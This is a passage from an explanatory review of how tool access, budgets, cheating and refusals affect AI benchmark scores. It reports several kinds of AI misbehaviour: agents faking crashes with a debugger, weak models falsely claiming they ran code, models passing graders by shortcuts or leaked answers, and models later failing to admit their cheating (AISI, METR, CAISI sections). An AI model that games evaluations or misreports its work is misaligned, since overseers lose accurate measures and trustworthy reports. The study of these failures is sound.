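The agents could find most of the flaws by reading. Extra tools helped Claude Code more than Codex, and cut Claude Code's false reports from 17 to 4. But neither agent proved any case until it could run its test programs. Lee and colleagues' own scaffold, SLYP, did prove some cases without execution, one with Claude Opus 4.6 and two with GPT-5.4.

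The scores for finding flaws are probably too high. They count each agent's best of three runs on every component, and the list of 64 functions covers only flaws that one of the tested agents or an outside researcher had found, so a flaw that everyone missed lowered no agent's score. These problems don't affect the contrast between the columns for proving flaws, which is the study's strongest evidence that code execution helps.

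*Patch-to-PoC* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a debugger adds little once an agent can run the programs it writes. The researchers gave agents the published fixes for 100 known vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. From each fix, the agent had to write a proof of concept (PoC), a program that demonstrates the flaw, in this case by crashing the unfixed kernel. The researchers then removed one kind of help at a time. The table shows how many of the 100 flaws each model reproduced.

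| What the researchers removed | GPT-5.1 Codex Max | GPT-5.1 Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56 | 47 |
| Debugger | 55 | 47 |
| Instructions on how to approach the work | 50 | 46 |
| Specialized command-line programs | 46 | 50 |
| Developers' notes on the repair | 39 | 36 |

Removing the debugger reduced the stronger model's successes by one and did not reduce the other model's. That one-point difference is not meaningful, because the stronger model scored 52 instead of 56 when Pu and colleagues repeated its run with nothing removed. Removing the developers' notes reduced successes far more, because the notes often described the flaw and sometimes how to trigger it.

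The agents used the debugger often, but mostly to confirm their existing hypotheses. Using it rarely corrected their misunderstandings of what caused a flaw. In four cases, an agent used the debugger to fake a crash, which the researchers counted as a failure.

All of these agents could still run programs on a virtual machine and see whether the kernel crashed. This feedback probably mattered, since successful runs took between four and five versions of the program on average, but the experiment does not show how the agents would have done without it. It is also weak evidence about finding new flaws, because the agents could already see from the repair roughly where to look.

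### More context instead of more execution

In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) looked at information rather than execution. They ran 24 combinations of model and scaffold on a real program whose vulnerabilities were not public. The agents read the source code but were told not to run it. A later stage of the study separately confirmed the agents' findings.

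For four of the models, the researchers also varied the prompt and the information about the program. The minimal prompt contained only a request to find vulnerabilities. The detailed prompt added a list of common types of flaw and advice on avoiding false reports. The richest version also included a map of which functions in the program call each other and where outside data enters. The table gives the average number of confirmed vulnerabilities per run. The last column compares the richest version with the minimal prompt and gives severe flaws more weight.

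| Model | Minimal prompt | Detailed prompt | Detailed prompt and map | Change in weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.0 | 21.0 | 25.5 | +86% |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.5 | 71.5 | 42.0 | +36% |
| Composer-2.5 | 72.5 | 91.5 | 87.0 | +20% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.0 | 86.5 | 80.0 | +2% |

Galea Curmi and Wilde conclude that the benefit shrinks steadily as models get stronger. This is true of the percentage gains but not of the absolute gains in weighted score, which were 46.5 for Gemma, 42.5 for GLM, 50.5 for Composer and 6 for GPT-5.5. Only GPT-5.5, the frontier model, gained much less than the others. The share of its reports that failed review or remained unresolved also fell, from 10.0% to 5.3%.

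The headline percentages also obscure opposite effects. The detailed prompt helped every model and more than doubled GLM's count. Adding the map then helped only Gemma and reduced GLM's findings by almost 30. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain because each condition had only two runs and results differed widely between runs, but these runs provide no evidence that the map generally helps.

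The models also found different flaws. Together, the 24 combinations found 265 confirmed vulnerabilities. The most productive combination found 60.4% of them in its two runs, and 14.3% were found by only one combination. Running several models can therefore reveal flaws that better prompts for a single model might miss.

### Can a text-only model recognize a flaw?

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities, including a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system and a 27-year-old flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD. The model worked in a container where it could run code and test its ideas. AISLE, a company with its own AI system for finding vulnerabilities, replied that much of this ability was already widely available.

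In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort, AISLE's chief scientist, gave eight mostly small models the function that contained the FreeBSD flaw and some information about where the function's data came from. Each model answered once, without tools, and all eight found the flaw. The OpenBSD flaw was harder, and only one of eight models, GPT-OSS-120b, worked it out fully, while another got part of it.

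A model that calls all code vulnerable would also have found the FreeBSD flaw. After a reader raised this problem, Fort gave six of the models both the original function and the repaired one, three times each. They flagged the original every time, but they also flagged the repaired version in 12 of 18 runs. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time. For most of these models, a report of a flaw in this function was very weak evidence that the flaw was there.

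Another objection is that the model was given the function, and that finding it is much of the difficulty. A person or another program has to pick it out of millions of lines. In an earlier test quoted on the website noperator, OpenAI's o3 found a known flaw in 8 of 100 runs, but in only 1 of 100 when it received more of the surrounding code.

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested the objection on the two Mythos flaws. The company, which sells code-scanning software, gave five models the whole file containing each flaw and ran each test eight times. No model described either flaw completely. On the FreeBSD file, Claude Opus 4.6 named the right function in seven runs, but only after reporting a different problem. GPT-5.4 made that function its main finding and explained part of the flaw in two runs.

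The models did much better with only the relevant function to read. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each identified the FreeBSD flaw in all eight runs, though without every detail. Semgrep presents its experiment as a failure to reproduce the Mythos findings. That is accurate for whole files, but its results for the isolated FreeBSD function support Fort's. The models again differed on the OpenBSD flaw. Claude Opus 4.6 found at least two of its three parts every time, while Gemini missed it every time.

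AISLE had answered the isolation objection a few days before Semgrep published its test. Fort's *System Over Model* describes a simple scanner that goes through every file in a project. It sends a model one request to summarize the file and another to look for flaws, then uses further rounds to try to rule out false reports. The models can search the project's text but can't run any code or decide where to look next.

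Six models were given the whole 1,653-line FreeBSD file and found the Mythos flaw in 13 of 18 runs. They wrongly reported it in the repaired file in 1 of 18. GPT-OSS-20b flagged the repaired function every time in the earlier test but never inside the scanner. The extra rounds of review probably explain much of the improvement, although the test also differed in other ways.

This is good evidence that a well-organized process without code execution can rediscover a fairly simple flaw, but weaker evidence about flaws in general. Fort wrote the scanner after Anthropic had published the example, tuned its prompts for memory errors, and did not include the OpenBSD flaw in the benchmark. He also expected the scanner to miss most of the 15 vulnerabilities that AISLE's full system had found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Independent results are limited so far. clearbluejar's *System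 Over Model, Tested* repeated the FreeBSD test on about 50 files with two open-weight models, and both seemed to miss the flaw at first.

A scan of the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files, left hundreds of possible flaws even after the scanner reviewed its own findings. Fort examined the 30 to 40 most promising with the help of coding assistants. Several were real, and a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed at least one. AISLE gave FreeBSD's security team a working demonstration of another, a memory error that seems to be about 26 years old. The scanner found the candidates by reading the code, but that demonstration required running it, as in Lee and colleagues' experiment.

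### The same kind of test with newer models

Much of the recent progress has come from the models themselves. For *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security firm Irregular tested two OpenAI models on real software and hardware. On hard challenges, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 17% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 39%. On easy ones, their success rates were 14% and 63%. Neither model solved any challenge in the most difficult group.

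The UK AI Security Institute reported an even sharper difference in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026). A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practicing attacks. This one represented a well-protected company, and the institute had not planted a way in. GPT-5.6 Sol never took over the network, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra did so without human help in every run they completed. Both Astra models did original security research in the process.

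The test was easier in some ways than an attack on a real company. Nobody was defending the network, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. But GPT-5.6 Sol could also act on the network as an agent, so access to tools alone can't explain why the newer models succeeded. Unless the newer models also had a larger budget or a better scaffold, the difference came from the models themselves. No model had beaten the institute's small, weakly defended network until Claude Mythos Preview did in April. By December, a typical successful attack by GPT-6.2 Astra on the hardest network cost $168.

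## When does a tool change nothing or make things worse?

Tools lowered scores in several of the comparisons so far. GPT-5, for example, lost almost seven points on medical questions when it had a computer. These losses have several causes, some of which matter much less for current models than for older or smaller ones.

### Models too weak to use the tool

A model benefits from an interpreter only if it can write a program that runs. Ran and colleagues' test of environmental calculations included two ClimateGPT models, which are language models adapted to climate science. The 13-billion-parameter version solved 3.7% of the problems in prose and 0.8% with code, and the 70-billion version solved 4.1% and 3.1%. The researchers attribute the drops to the burden of writing code. The drops are small because both models solved few problems with either method. The smallest model in Cheng and colleagues'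 sandbox study started from a higher score and dropped 13.5 points in mathematics with the sandbox.

Weak models also sometimes claimed to have run code when they had not. Ran and colleagues confirmed ten such cases, eight from the ClimateGPT models and two from Qwen3.6-27B. They found none in frontier models.

Unrestricted use of a calculator can lower a small model's accuracy. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.2 3B on GSM-Hard, a set of math word problems with large numbers. The model used the calculator on 97% of the problems and solved 2% of them. When they allowed calls on only 20% of the problems, it solved 14%.

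In *Are Tools All We Need?*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tried to find out where such losses arise by changing one part of the tool setup at a time. They used school word problems, most with added distracting text. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Condition | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prose | 85.4 | 91.4 | 90.7 |
| Tool-style prompt, no tool | 84.8 | 78.6 | 86.8 |
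| Calculator that returns nothing useful | 30.6 | 50.9 | 48.8 |
| Working calculator | 52.1 | 75.8 | 76.6 |
| Calculator that returns the correct final answer | 89.2 | 93.4 | 82.2 |

With a working calculator, all three models scored 14 to 33 points lower than in prose. For Qwen3-4B, the researchers attribute a loss of 54 points to the procedure for calling tools, a loss of less than one point to the prompt format, and a gain of 21 points to the calculator's results. This division probably exaggerates both the harm from the procedure and the benefit of the results, because a model that calls the calculator and gets nothing useful back may fail for lack of the result rather than because of the procedure itself.

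The total loss doesn't depend on that division. The distractions don't explain it either, since the gap was slightly wider on the original problems. Wrong arithmetic can't be the whole cause, because GPT-4.1-mini did worse with the calculator than in prose even when the calculator returned the correct final answer. All three models could already solve at least 85% of these problems in prose, so a calculator could fix few wrong answers and disrupt many correct ones.

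### Questions that need knowledge

*ToolLibGen* (2025) compares prose with two kinds of tool, a bare Python interpreter and a library of functions, on multiple-choice questions from SuperGPQA, a test of graduate-level knowledge. GPT-5 built the library by extracting functions from solved problems in the same field and merging them into a few thousand general ones. For each question, the model searches the library and receives the five best matches. The table shows the change from prose in percentage points.

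| Model | Interpreter: science | Interpreter: mathematics | Interpreter: medicine | Library: science | Library: mathematics | Library: medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −4.0 | −3.8 | −7.0 | +2.7 | +4.4 | +3.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | −1.8 | −3.7 | −1.7 | +4.4 | +3.3 | +11.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | −2.2 | −3.4 | −4.9 | +2.8 | +1.5 | +6.1 |

The bare interpreter lowered all nine scores on these questions, so the paper's conclusion that it "does not always outperform" prose is an understatement. On DeepMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, the interpreter made little difference, changing scores by −0.8 to +1.4 points.

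The library helped in all nine cases because its functions contained methods as well as a way to calculate, and supplying methods is a different benefit from executing code. GPT-5 wrote the functions, so part of the gain may be knowledge passed from a stronger model to weaker ones, and a written list of the same formulas might have produced some of it. The paper also reports much larger gains, such as 20 points for GPT-4.1 in science, on questions that GPT-5 had used to build the library, but those gains are weak evidence of how much the library helps with new questions.

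### Wrong results, empty results and unused tools

A search engine can supply missing facts, but it can also lead a model to abandon a correct answer. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026), Żywot, Chen and colleagues gave two Qwen3 models web search, Python and a file reader. On 198 graduate-level science questions from the GPQA test, the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 44.9% to 39.9%, and the 32-billion-parameter model's fell from 53.5% to 47.0%. These are drops of ten and thirteen questions, so either could be due to chance.

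The recorded runs show how a tool can cause such a loss. In one, a search returned the wrong value for an identifier the model could have recalled correctly, and the model then ran a program on that value. In others, the search found nothing, and the model reported that it did not have enough information instead of giving the correct answer from memory. The same tools raised the smaller model's score from 4.8% to 15.2% on GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that often require looking things up.

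Letting the models reason before acting cut the larger model's loss on GPQA from 6.5 points to 1.0, but hardly changed the smaller model's loss. In a version where the 8-billion-parameter model planned the work and passed tool calls to helpers, reasoning reduced the calls on GPQA from 72 to 5 and raised the score from 42.4% to 58.6%. Removing the Python helper then raised the scores slightly, by two questions on GPQA and three problems on the AIME. Those differences are probably noise, particularly on the AIME, where the planner had stopped calling tools.

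A tool can also lower a model's accuracy when the model doesn't use it. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked six models 500 easy questions, such as which planet is closest to the Sun. They then repeated the questions with a related tool available that could not answer them, such as one for looking up current astronomical data. The share of correct answers fell from 98.2% to 63.5%.

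Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's score fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool in only 7.8% of cases. Once it had a weather tool, it stopped identifying an anemometer, an instrument that measures wind speed, and replied that it could only provide weather information. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 34 points, while gpt-oss-20b lost about one and Grok 4.1 Fast none, so the problem depends more on the particular model than on its general ability. Adding one sentence about the tool's scope raised Flash-Lite's score to 64.4%.

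Each of these tools did one narrow job, which may have led some models to act as if their only role was to do that job. A model with a Python interpreter has less reason to refuse a question, so its losses may be much smaller.

### An agent loop for a one-step task

Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, asked models to write a single missing function in Django, a web framework. In one condition, the prompt contained the rest of the file and the model answered once. In the other, the model worked in SWE-agent, received only the file's location and had ten steps to open the file, write the function and submit it. The SWE-agent-LM models in the table are Qwen models that other researchers had further trained on records of agents repairing software.

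| Model | One answer (%) | Agent, 10 steps (%) | Agent, 75 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 52.9 | 0.0 | not tested |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | 5.8 | 24.5 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 64.1 | 8.6 | not tested |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | 66.6 | 39.6 | 63.5 |

The agents probably ran out of steps, since the one model allowed 75 steps regained almost all the performance it had lost. Even then, it did no better than with a single answer. Everything it needed was in one file, so it had nothing more to find by working in steps. SWE-agent-LM-7B is an exception only because its training had damaged its single answers, in which it often wrapped code in tags that the grading software could not read.

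An extra tool can use up steps in the same way. *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026) describes a scaffold for software repair that revised its own instructions over several rounds. With Claude Haiku on C++ tasks, these revisions raised the success rate from 11.1% to 22.2%. When the researchers installed a tool for finding duplicated code beforehand, the rate ended at 9.3%, because the scaffold used its rounds to integrate the tool instead of improving its instructions. This result covers only one model and one language, and the percentages could come from as few as 54 attempts.

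### Right answers with weaker reasoning

A tool may raise a model's score and still make its work worse. Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) looked for this effect in competition mathematics in *From Proof to Program*. They used GPT-5 to select 1,679 problems that Python helps with but can't fully solve, then tested seven models on 1,000 of them, with and without a code interpreter.

Besides checking the final answer, they judged the reasoning in three ways, using only solutions with correct answers. GPT-5 compared a model's solutions with and without code and chose the one with fewer errors in logic, assumptions, strategy and algebra. It also counted how many steps of a reference solution were missing. A separate model, trained to grade individual steps, scored each solution.

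| Model | Correct without code (%) | Correct with code (%) | Judge preferred the solution without code (%) | Step score without code | Step score with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0 | 28.7 | 58.6 | 93.0 | 88.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6 | 27.0 | 54.4 | 88.6 | 85.9 |
| o4-mini | 45.1 | 64.4 | 49.0 | 73.6 | 67.9 |
| GPT-5 | 67.5 | 71.9 | 56.0 | 57.5 | 50.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3 | 25.1 | 52.7 | 65.0 | 68.5 |
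| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4 | 45.7 | 54.6 | 81.5 | 78.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0 | 40.5 | 41.3 | 77.9 | 57.8 |

The paper's summary reports a 19.3-point rise in accuracy with code and says that solutions without code won up to 41.5% more often, but these figures come from different models. The rise in accuracy was for o4-mini, and the judge slightly preferred that model's solutions with code. The 41.5% comes from GPT-4.1-mini, which became less accurate with code and whose solutions without code won by 58.6 to 41.4. The judge preferred solutions with code for only two models, the same two that gained most from the interpreter.

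The other measures point to weaker reasoning, but not conclusively. All seven models left out more of the reference steps when they had code, an average of 48.8% compared with 46.2% without it, and six of the seven had lower step scores. But a solution can skip reference steps because it takes another valid route. The step grader may also be unreliable, since it rated GPT-4.1-mini far above GPT-5. And if code let a model solve harder problems, more of its correct solutions would be to hard problems, which could lower the average quality of those solutions even if the model reasoned the same way.

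The examples are more convincing than the averages. One problem asks for every set of six consecutive positive integers that can be split into three pairs so that the products of two pairs add up to the product of the third. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a script that tried all the pairings for starting numbers up to a limit. The script found the three correct sets, and the model wrote that the search "strongly suggests these are the only solutions". Each pairing gives a quadratic equation for the starting number, so solving the equations would have proved that there are no others.

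GPT-5 also sorted the errors by type. With code, the models made fewer mistakes in algebra and arithmetic, but nearly all made more in logic, assumptions and strategy. Fewer solutions were free of errors. The gap in reasoning quality generally widened as a model ran code more often, though harder problems might lead to both more runs and weaker arguments. Two of the researchers then read the ten most suspicious solutions from each model and found that 54.3% used computation in place of an argument. This rate does not apply to solutions in general.

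To fix the problem in GPT-4.1, the researchers first prompted it to treat code results only as hints. The judge then preferred its new solutions to its ordinary ones with code 52.7% of the time, but GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%. They also trained the model on pairs of solutions with the same results, one that explained its reasoning and one rewritten to rely on the code. After this training, the judge preferred the model's solutions 58.2% of the time, the share of missing steps fell from 49.9% to 46.6%, and accuracy rose slightly, from 27.0% to 27.6%. The step score fell from 85.9 to 83.3, so training improved two of the three measures of reasoning in the one model they tried.

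### Choosing between code and prose

A model would avoid many of these losses if it used the tool only when it helped. Wu and colleagues tested how well models make this choice with web search, using questions that asked them to describe people, places and things from real conversations. Having the choice didn't improve GPT-5.5's factual accuracy, which was 0.85 without search, 0.86 when it had to search every time, and 0.85 when it could choose. Taking the better of its answers with and without search to each question would have scored 0.94, but this overstates what better choices could achieve because it also counts lucky variation between the two runs.

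When Mistral Small 3.1 could choose whether to search, it never did and scored 0.70. It scored 0.83 when it had to search. For gpt-oss-120b, searching improved 44% of the answers that had been weak or middling without it, but worsened 32% of the good ones.

Models also call calculators they don't need. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B did so on 38.2% of arithmetic questions. Prompting models to use tools less also suppressed calls on hard tasks that needed them, according to *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026). When Llama 3.1 8B had to reason before acting, its accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2% because it described tool calls without making them.

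Some evidence suggests that stronger models are better at choosing when to use a tool. In tests where every available tool was irrelevant, *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* reports that leading models called one 19.8% of the time, compared with up to 37.5% for open models. But none of these studies compares successive generations of models on the same test, so it's unclear whether the choice improved in 2026. For calculation, at least, a bad choice now does less harm, since the current models in Ran and colleagues' study did about as well in prose as with code.

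### Where to expect no gain

Frontier models mostly no longer have trouble writing a working program, though small models still do. Tight limits on steps and context also matter less now, at least for short tasks, because developers can let agents run longer.

A tool also can't raise the score on a task that the model already does reliably without it, such as finding the right file in Lin and colleagues' repair experiment. Such tasks have become more common as models improve.

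It is still hard for tools to help with tasks that depend on choosing the right method, as Ran and colleagues' problem about smoke on an overcast night showed. Misleading tool results are also still a risk for strong models. The best evidence that search results override what a model correctly remembers comes from small Qwen models, but Claude Code and Codex also submitted wrong repairs after their own tests had passed.

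## What else could explain the measured gains?

Any other difference between runs with and without tools can change the measured gain. A larger token budget in the run with tools, or an answer found online, makes the tools look more useful than they are, while a test machine that runs out of memory makes them look less useful. Researchers have measured several of these effects, which range from a fraction of a point to almost forty points.

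### More tokens and more attempts

An agent with tools can usually write more, revise more and make more attempts, which may raise its score even if the tools themselves don't help. For example, Naptime's headline gain came partly from extra attempts. The gain from tools can shrink when the model also gets extra attempts without them, as it did when OpenAI's early Codex model answered each school word problem forty times both with and without tools.

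*AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating the effect of the tools from the effect of the budget. The benchmark has 341 tasks, which require Lean proofs of theorems from advanced mathematics courses, books and papers. The model receives the formal statement and an ordinary proof, and usually has to write many definitions and smaller results that Lean's library lacks. Agents could spend up to $200 on each task.

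On the 230 tasks with a single missing proof, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 2.6% with a single request and no tools, and 70.9% as an agent. Gemini 3.7 Flash went from 1.3% to 64.3%. These gains of more than 60 points combine the effects of tools and a much larger budget. The researchers then kept the agent loop and the $200 limit, and removed only the tools. The table shows how many of 72 tasks each model solved.

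| Tools available | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| All (three runs) | 43, 44, 43 | 38, 36, 38 |
| No way to run short pieces of Lean | 45 | 36 |
| No search of Lean's library | 44 | 35 |
| No way to compile the whole project | 39 | 24 |
| No way to run or compile Lean | 4 | 1 |
| File commands only | 1 | 1 |

When they couldn't run or compile Lean, both agents solved almost nothing, even though they could still read files and edit their proofs under the same spending limit. The agents may still have spent different amounts with and without Lean, but this result is strong evidence that most of the gain came from Lean's feedback rather than from the budget.

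For agents that had all the tools, though, extra effort could raise scores a lot. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 114 of the 341 tasks at medium reasoning effort and 201 at a higher setting, a rise of 25.5 points with no change in tools. The scaffold didn't let an agent give up until it had used 10% of its budget, and the researchers estimate that this rule raised the score of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which often gave up early, from 141 tasks to 180. If a study allowed this much extra effort only in its tool condition, it could report a large gain even if the tool didn't help.

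The effect varies by model. Claude Fable 5 solved 181 tasks at both effort settings the researchers tried, and the rule against giving up early didn't help it.

### Two scaffolds with the same budget

Changing the scaffold changed scores a lot in software repair and in ARC Prize's puzzle games, but it made little difference in AutoformBench. Claude Opus 5 solved 218 of the 341 tasks in Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial scaffold, and 211 in the simple loop the researchers used for every model. Both scaffolds had the same Lean tools, grader and $200 limit. Claude Code kept its own commands for reading and editing files, but the researchers switched off its shell, web access and helper agents.

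Claude Code's lead of seven tasks over the common loop is about 2 percentage points and could easily be chance. Both scaffolds solved the same 198 tasks and failed the same 110. Claude Code solved another 20 that the common loop failed, and the common loop solved 13 that Claude Code failed. If the two were equally good, those 33 tasks would split at least this unevenly about 30% of the time.

Claude Code may still be more efficient. In 18 of the 20 tasks that only Claude Code solved, Opus 5 followed the same mathematical approach in both scaffolds, but in the common loop it stopped with one or two proofs unfinished. The median cost on those 20 tasks was $56 with Claude Code and $120 with the common loop. This comparison is biased toward Claude Code because it includes only tasks on which the common loop failed, and failed runs tend to cost more.

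This comparison used one model, and about 60% of Claude Code's tool calls went to tools that both scaffolds shared. The result shows that a scaffold can matter little once tools and budget match, but not that unequal budgets caused the larger gaps elsewhere.

### Several tools in one comparison

When a study adds search and code execution together, readers may credit code execution with a gain that came from search. The gains on Humanity's Last Exam have this problem. The summary page *Humanity's Last Exam* lists two more pairs of scores, with gains of 13.1 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 12.3 for GPT-5.4.

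Search alone can produce a large gain on Humanity's Last Exam. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) tested agents from the search company Perplexity with and without web access. With search, Sonar Deep Research's score roughly tripled on Humanity's Last Exam and more than doubled on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Search made almost no difference on GPQA.

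Removing tools one at a time can lead to the opposite error. In AutoformBench, removing the tool for running Lean snippets made no clear difference, because the agents could still compile the whole project. When the researchers removed the compiling tool instead, GPT-5.6 Sol used the snippet tool to rebuild it on 26 of the 72 tasks. Researchers who removed only the snippet tool might have concluded that running Lean adds nothing.

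### Models trained to depend on tools

Sonar Deep Research is built around search, so its score without search may understate what a similar model could do if its developer had prepared it to work without it. That would exaggerate the measured gain from the tool, as happened with Bai and colleagues' mathematics model.

The size of this bias is unknown. To measure it, researchers would have to train two copies of a model with equal effort, one with tools and one without, and then compare their scores, testing each in the condition it was trained for. The bias may be absent in some models, since training Cheng and colleagues' small model with a computer improved its text-only scores.

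### Answers found during the test

Test answers posted on the web directly inflate the measured gain from tools, because only a model that can search can find them. A model that memorized an answer in training can give it with or without tools. Han and colleagues looked for retrieved answers in the records of three Perplexity agents. On about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, the agents retrieved a copy of the exam with answers from Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. In one case, an agent worked out its own answer, then replaced it with the one it had found.

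The questions with leaked answers might have been easier. To check, the researchers blocked Hugging Face and asked the same questions again. Accuracy on them fell by about 15%, which comes to about half a point at most over the whole exam. That is small beside the tool gains of 5 to 17 points reported there. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved pages from Hugging Face, so this leak probably raised their scores even less.

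Other sites may account for more of the leak. When the researchers limited the search to pages from before the exam's release, scores fell, most visibly for Sonar Deep Research. Some of the later pages probably contained answers, but others may have held legitimate information, so the drop is only an upper estimate of the leak. The estimate is also rough because the date filter missed pages with no recorded date.

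Marking every suspicious answer wrong overcorrects. In a change log to its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic described 11 cases in which a multi-agent system had reached answers in unintended ways on BrowseComp, a test of finding hard-to-locate facts online. Anthropic removed the leaks and reran those problems, and the system still solved 8 of the 11. Its score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%.

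### Passing the grader without doing the task

An agent can sometimes satisfy the automatic grader without doing the task as intended. A text-only model has fewer chances to do this because it can't explore or act on the test environment. Such passes therefore mostly inflate the scores of models with tools.

In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman searched past test records at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) for leaked answers and this kind of shortcut. The table gives the share of runs that succeeded in either way.

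| Benchmark | Kind of task | Leaked answers | Shortcuts past the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Hacking puzzles | 0.3% | none reported |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software repair | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (internal version) | Exploiting known flaws | none reported | 4.8% |

These figures are lower bounds because the search could miss cases. The 4.8% figure depends heavily on a few tasks. According to CAISI, that benchmark had only 15 tasks, and several models found gaps in the same ones. Failed attempts were much more common than successes on most of CAISI's benchmarks, but they don't raise a score.

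*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model checked for cheating attempted it in tests of hacking ability. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. More capable models did not attempt to cheat consistently more or less often. Asking the models afterward was unreliable because they often failed to acknowledge what they had done. AISI reviews the records of its published tests by hand and believes that no successful cheating has inflated those results.

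In one evaluation, the result depended on how cheating attempts were scored. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tried to estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning how long a task takes a person when the model has an even chance of completing it. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same scaffold. According to R&D World, the estimated horizon was about 11.3 hours when METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes, and 71 hours (margin of error 13 to 11,400) when it left them out.

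METR did not consider any of the three a reliable measurement. Its usual rule of counting such attempts as failures can also understate ability, because a model may take a shortcut on a task it could have done properly.

### Machines that run out of memory or time

Other problems lower scores with tools and so hide part of the gain. For example, an agent may fail because its programs don't get enough memory, processing power or time on the test machine. These shortages don't affect a text-only model's score, because it runs no programs there.

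In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, the same Claude model attempted Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks done in a shell, under six limits on computing resources. With no limit, the score was 6 points higher than under the strictest limit, and the share of tasks that failed because of machine errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5%.

The score hardly changed as resources rose to three times the recommended level. The extra memory prevented crashes, but mostly in runs that would have failed anyway. Above that level, the model could use methods that stricter limits had ruled out, such as installing large software packages. On SWE-bench, five times the usual memory added only 1.54 points. The right limit depends on the question, because a test with tight limits measures how well an agent works on a small machine but understates what it could do on a large one.

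Time limits have a similar effect. Terminal-Bench now allows eight hours for every task in version 4.0, and its maintainers report that frontier models rarely or never run out of time. Faulty tasks can have an even larger effect. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. Fixing them raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points but hardly changed their ranking.

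### Refusals scored as failures

A model may also fail a task because its safeguards stop it from answering. Anthropic's filters for Claude Fable 5 block many requests about hacking, biology and chemistry. The evaluator can count a blocked request as a failure or let a weaker Claude model answer it. The table shows how much this choice changes the score. The Fable 5 result comes from *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, and the others come from Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026).

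| Model | Test | Weaker model answers (%) | Refusals count as failures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | GPQA Diamond | 93.18 | 55.56 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 85.02 | 79.03 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | SRE Bench | 22.90 | 10.69 |

The first column combines two models, and the second combines ability with willingness to answer, so neither isolates one model's ability. On SRE Bench, a weaker model helped with 195 of the 262 attempts.

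The effect of refusals on the measured gain depends on whether the model refuses equally often with and without tools. If tools would add 20 points but the model refuses 40% of the tasks in both cases, the measured gain is 12 points, assuming the refused tasks are typical. A model that refuses more often when it has a shell, because the request then looks more dangerous, would show an even smaller gain, or a loss.

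### Ceilings and the choice of tasks

A test may not measure the gain if it is too easy, as the AIME now is, or so hard that the model fails with or without tools. All nine models solved the same 129 tasks in AutoformBench and none solved another 59, so more than half of the tasks can't be used to tell which model is better.

Removing tasks that a model solves with or without tools makes a test more sensitive, but it also changes the size of the gain. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks without tools, and the same 50 plus 10 more with them. If the test's designers drop those 50, the gain doubles from 10 percentage points to 20, although neither the model nor the tools have changed. Gains in percentage points are therefore hard to compare between benchmarks whose designers selected tasks differently.

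### Which results become public

Developers choose which of their own comparisons to publish. If they prefer to publish those in which tools helped a lot, the published gains will be larger than the typical gain. They may also omit the text-only score, as OpenAI did for GPT-5 on FrontierMath. Nobody outside these companies can measure the bias, because they can't see the unpublished scores.

Outside testing only partly solves this. METR discloses that its post on GPT-5.6 Sol needed review and approval from OpenAI's communications and legal teams, because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. The review doesn't mean OpenAI changed the findings, and the post is unflattering to the model.

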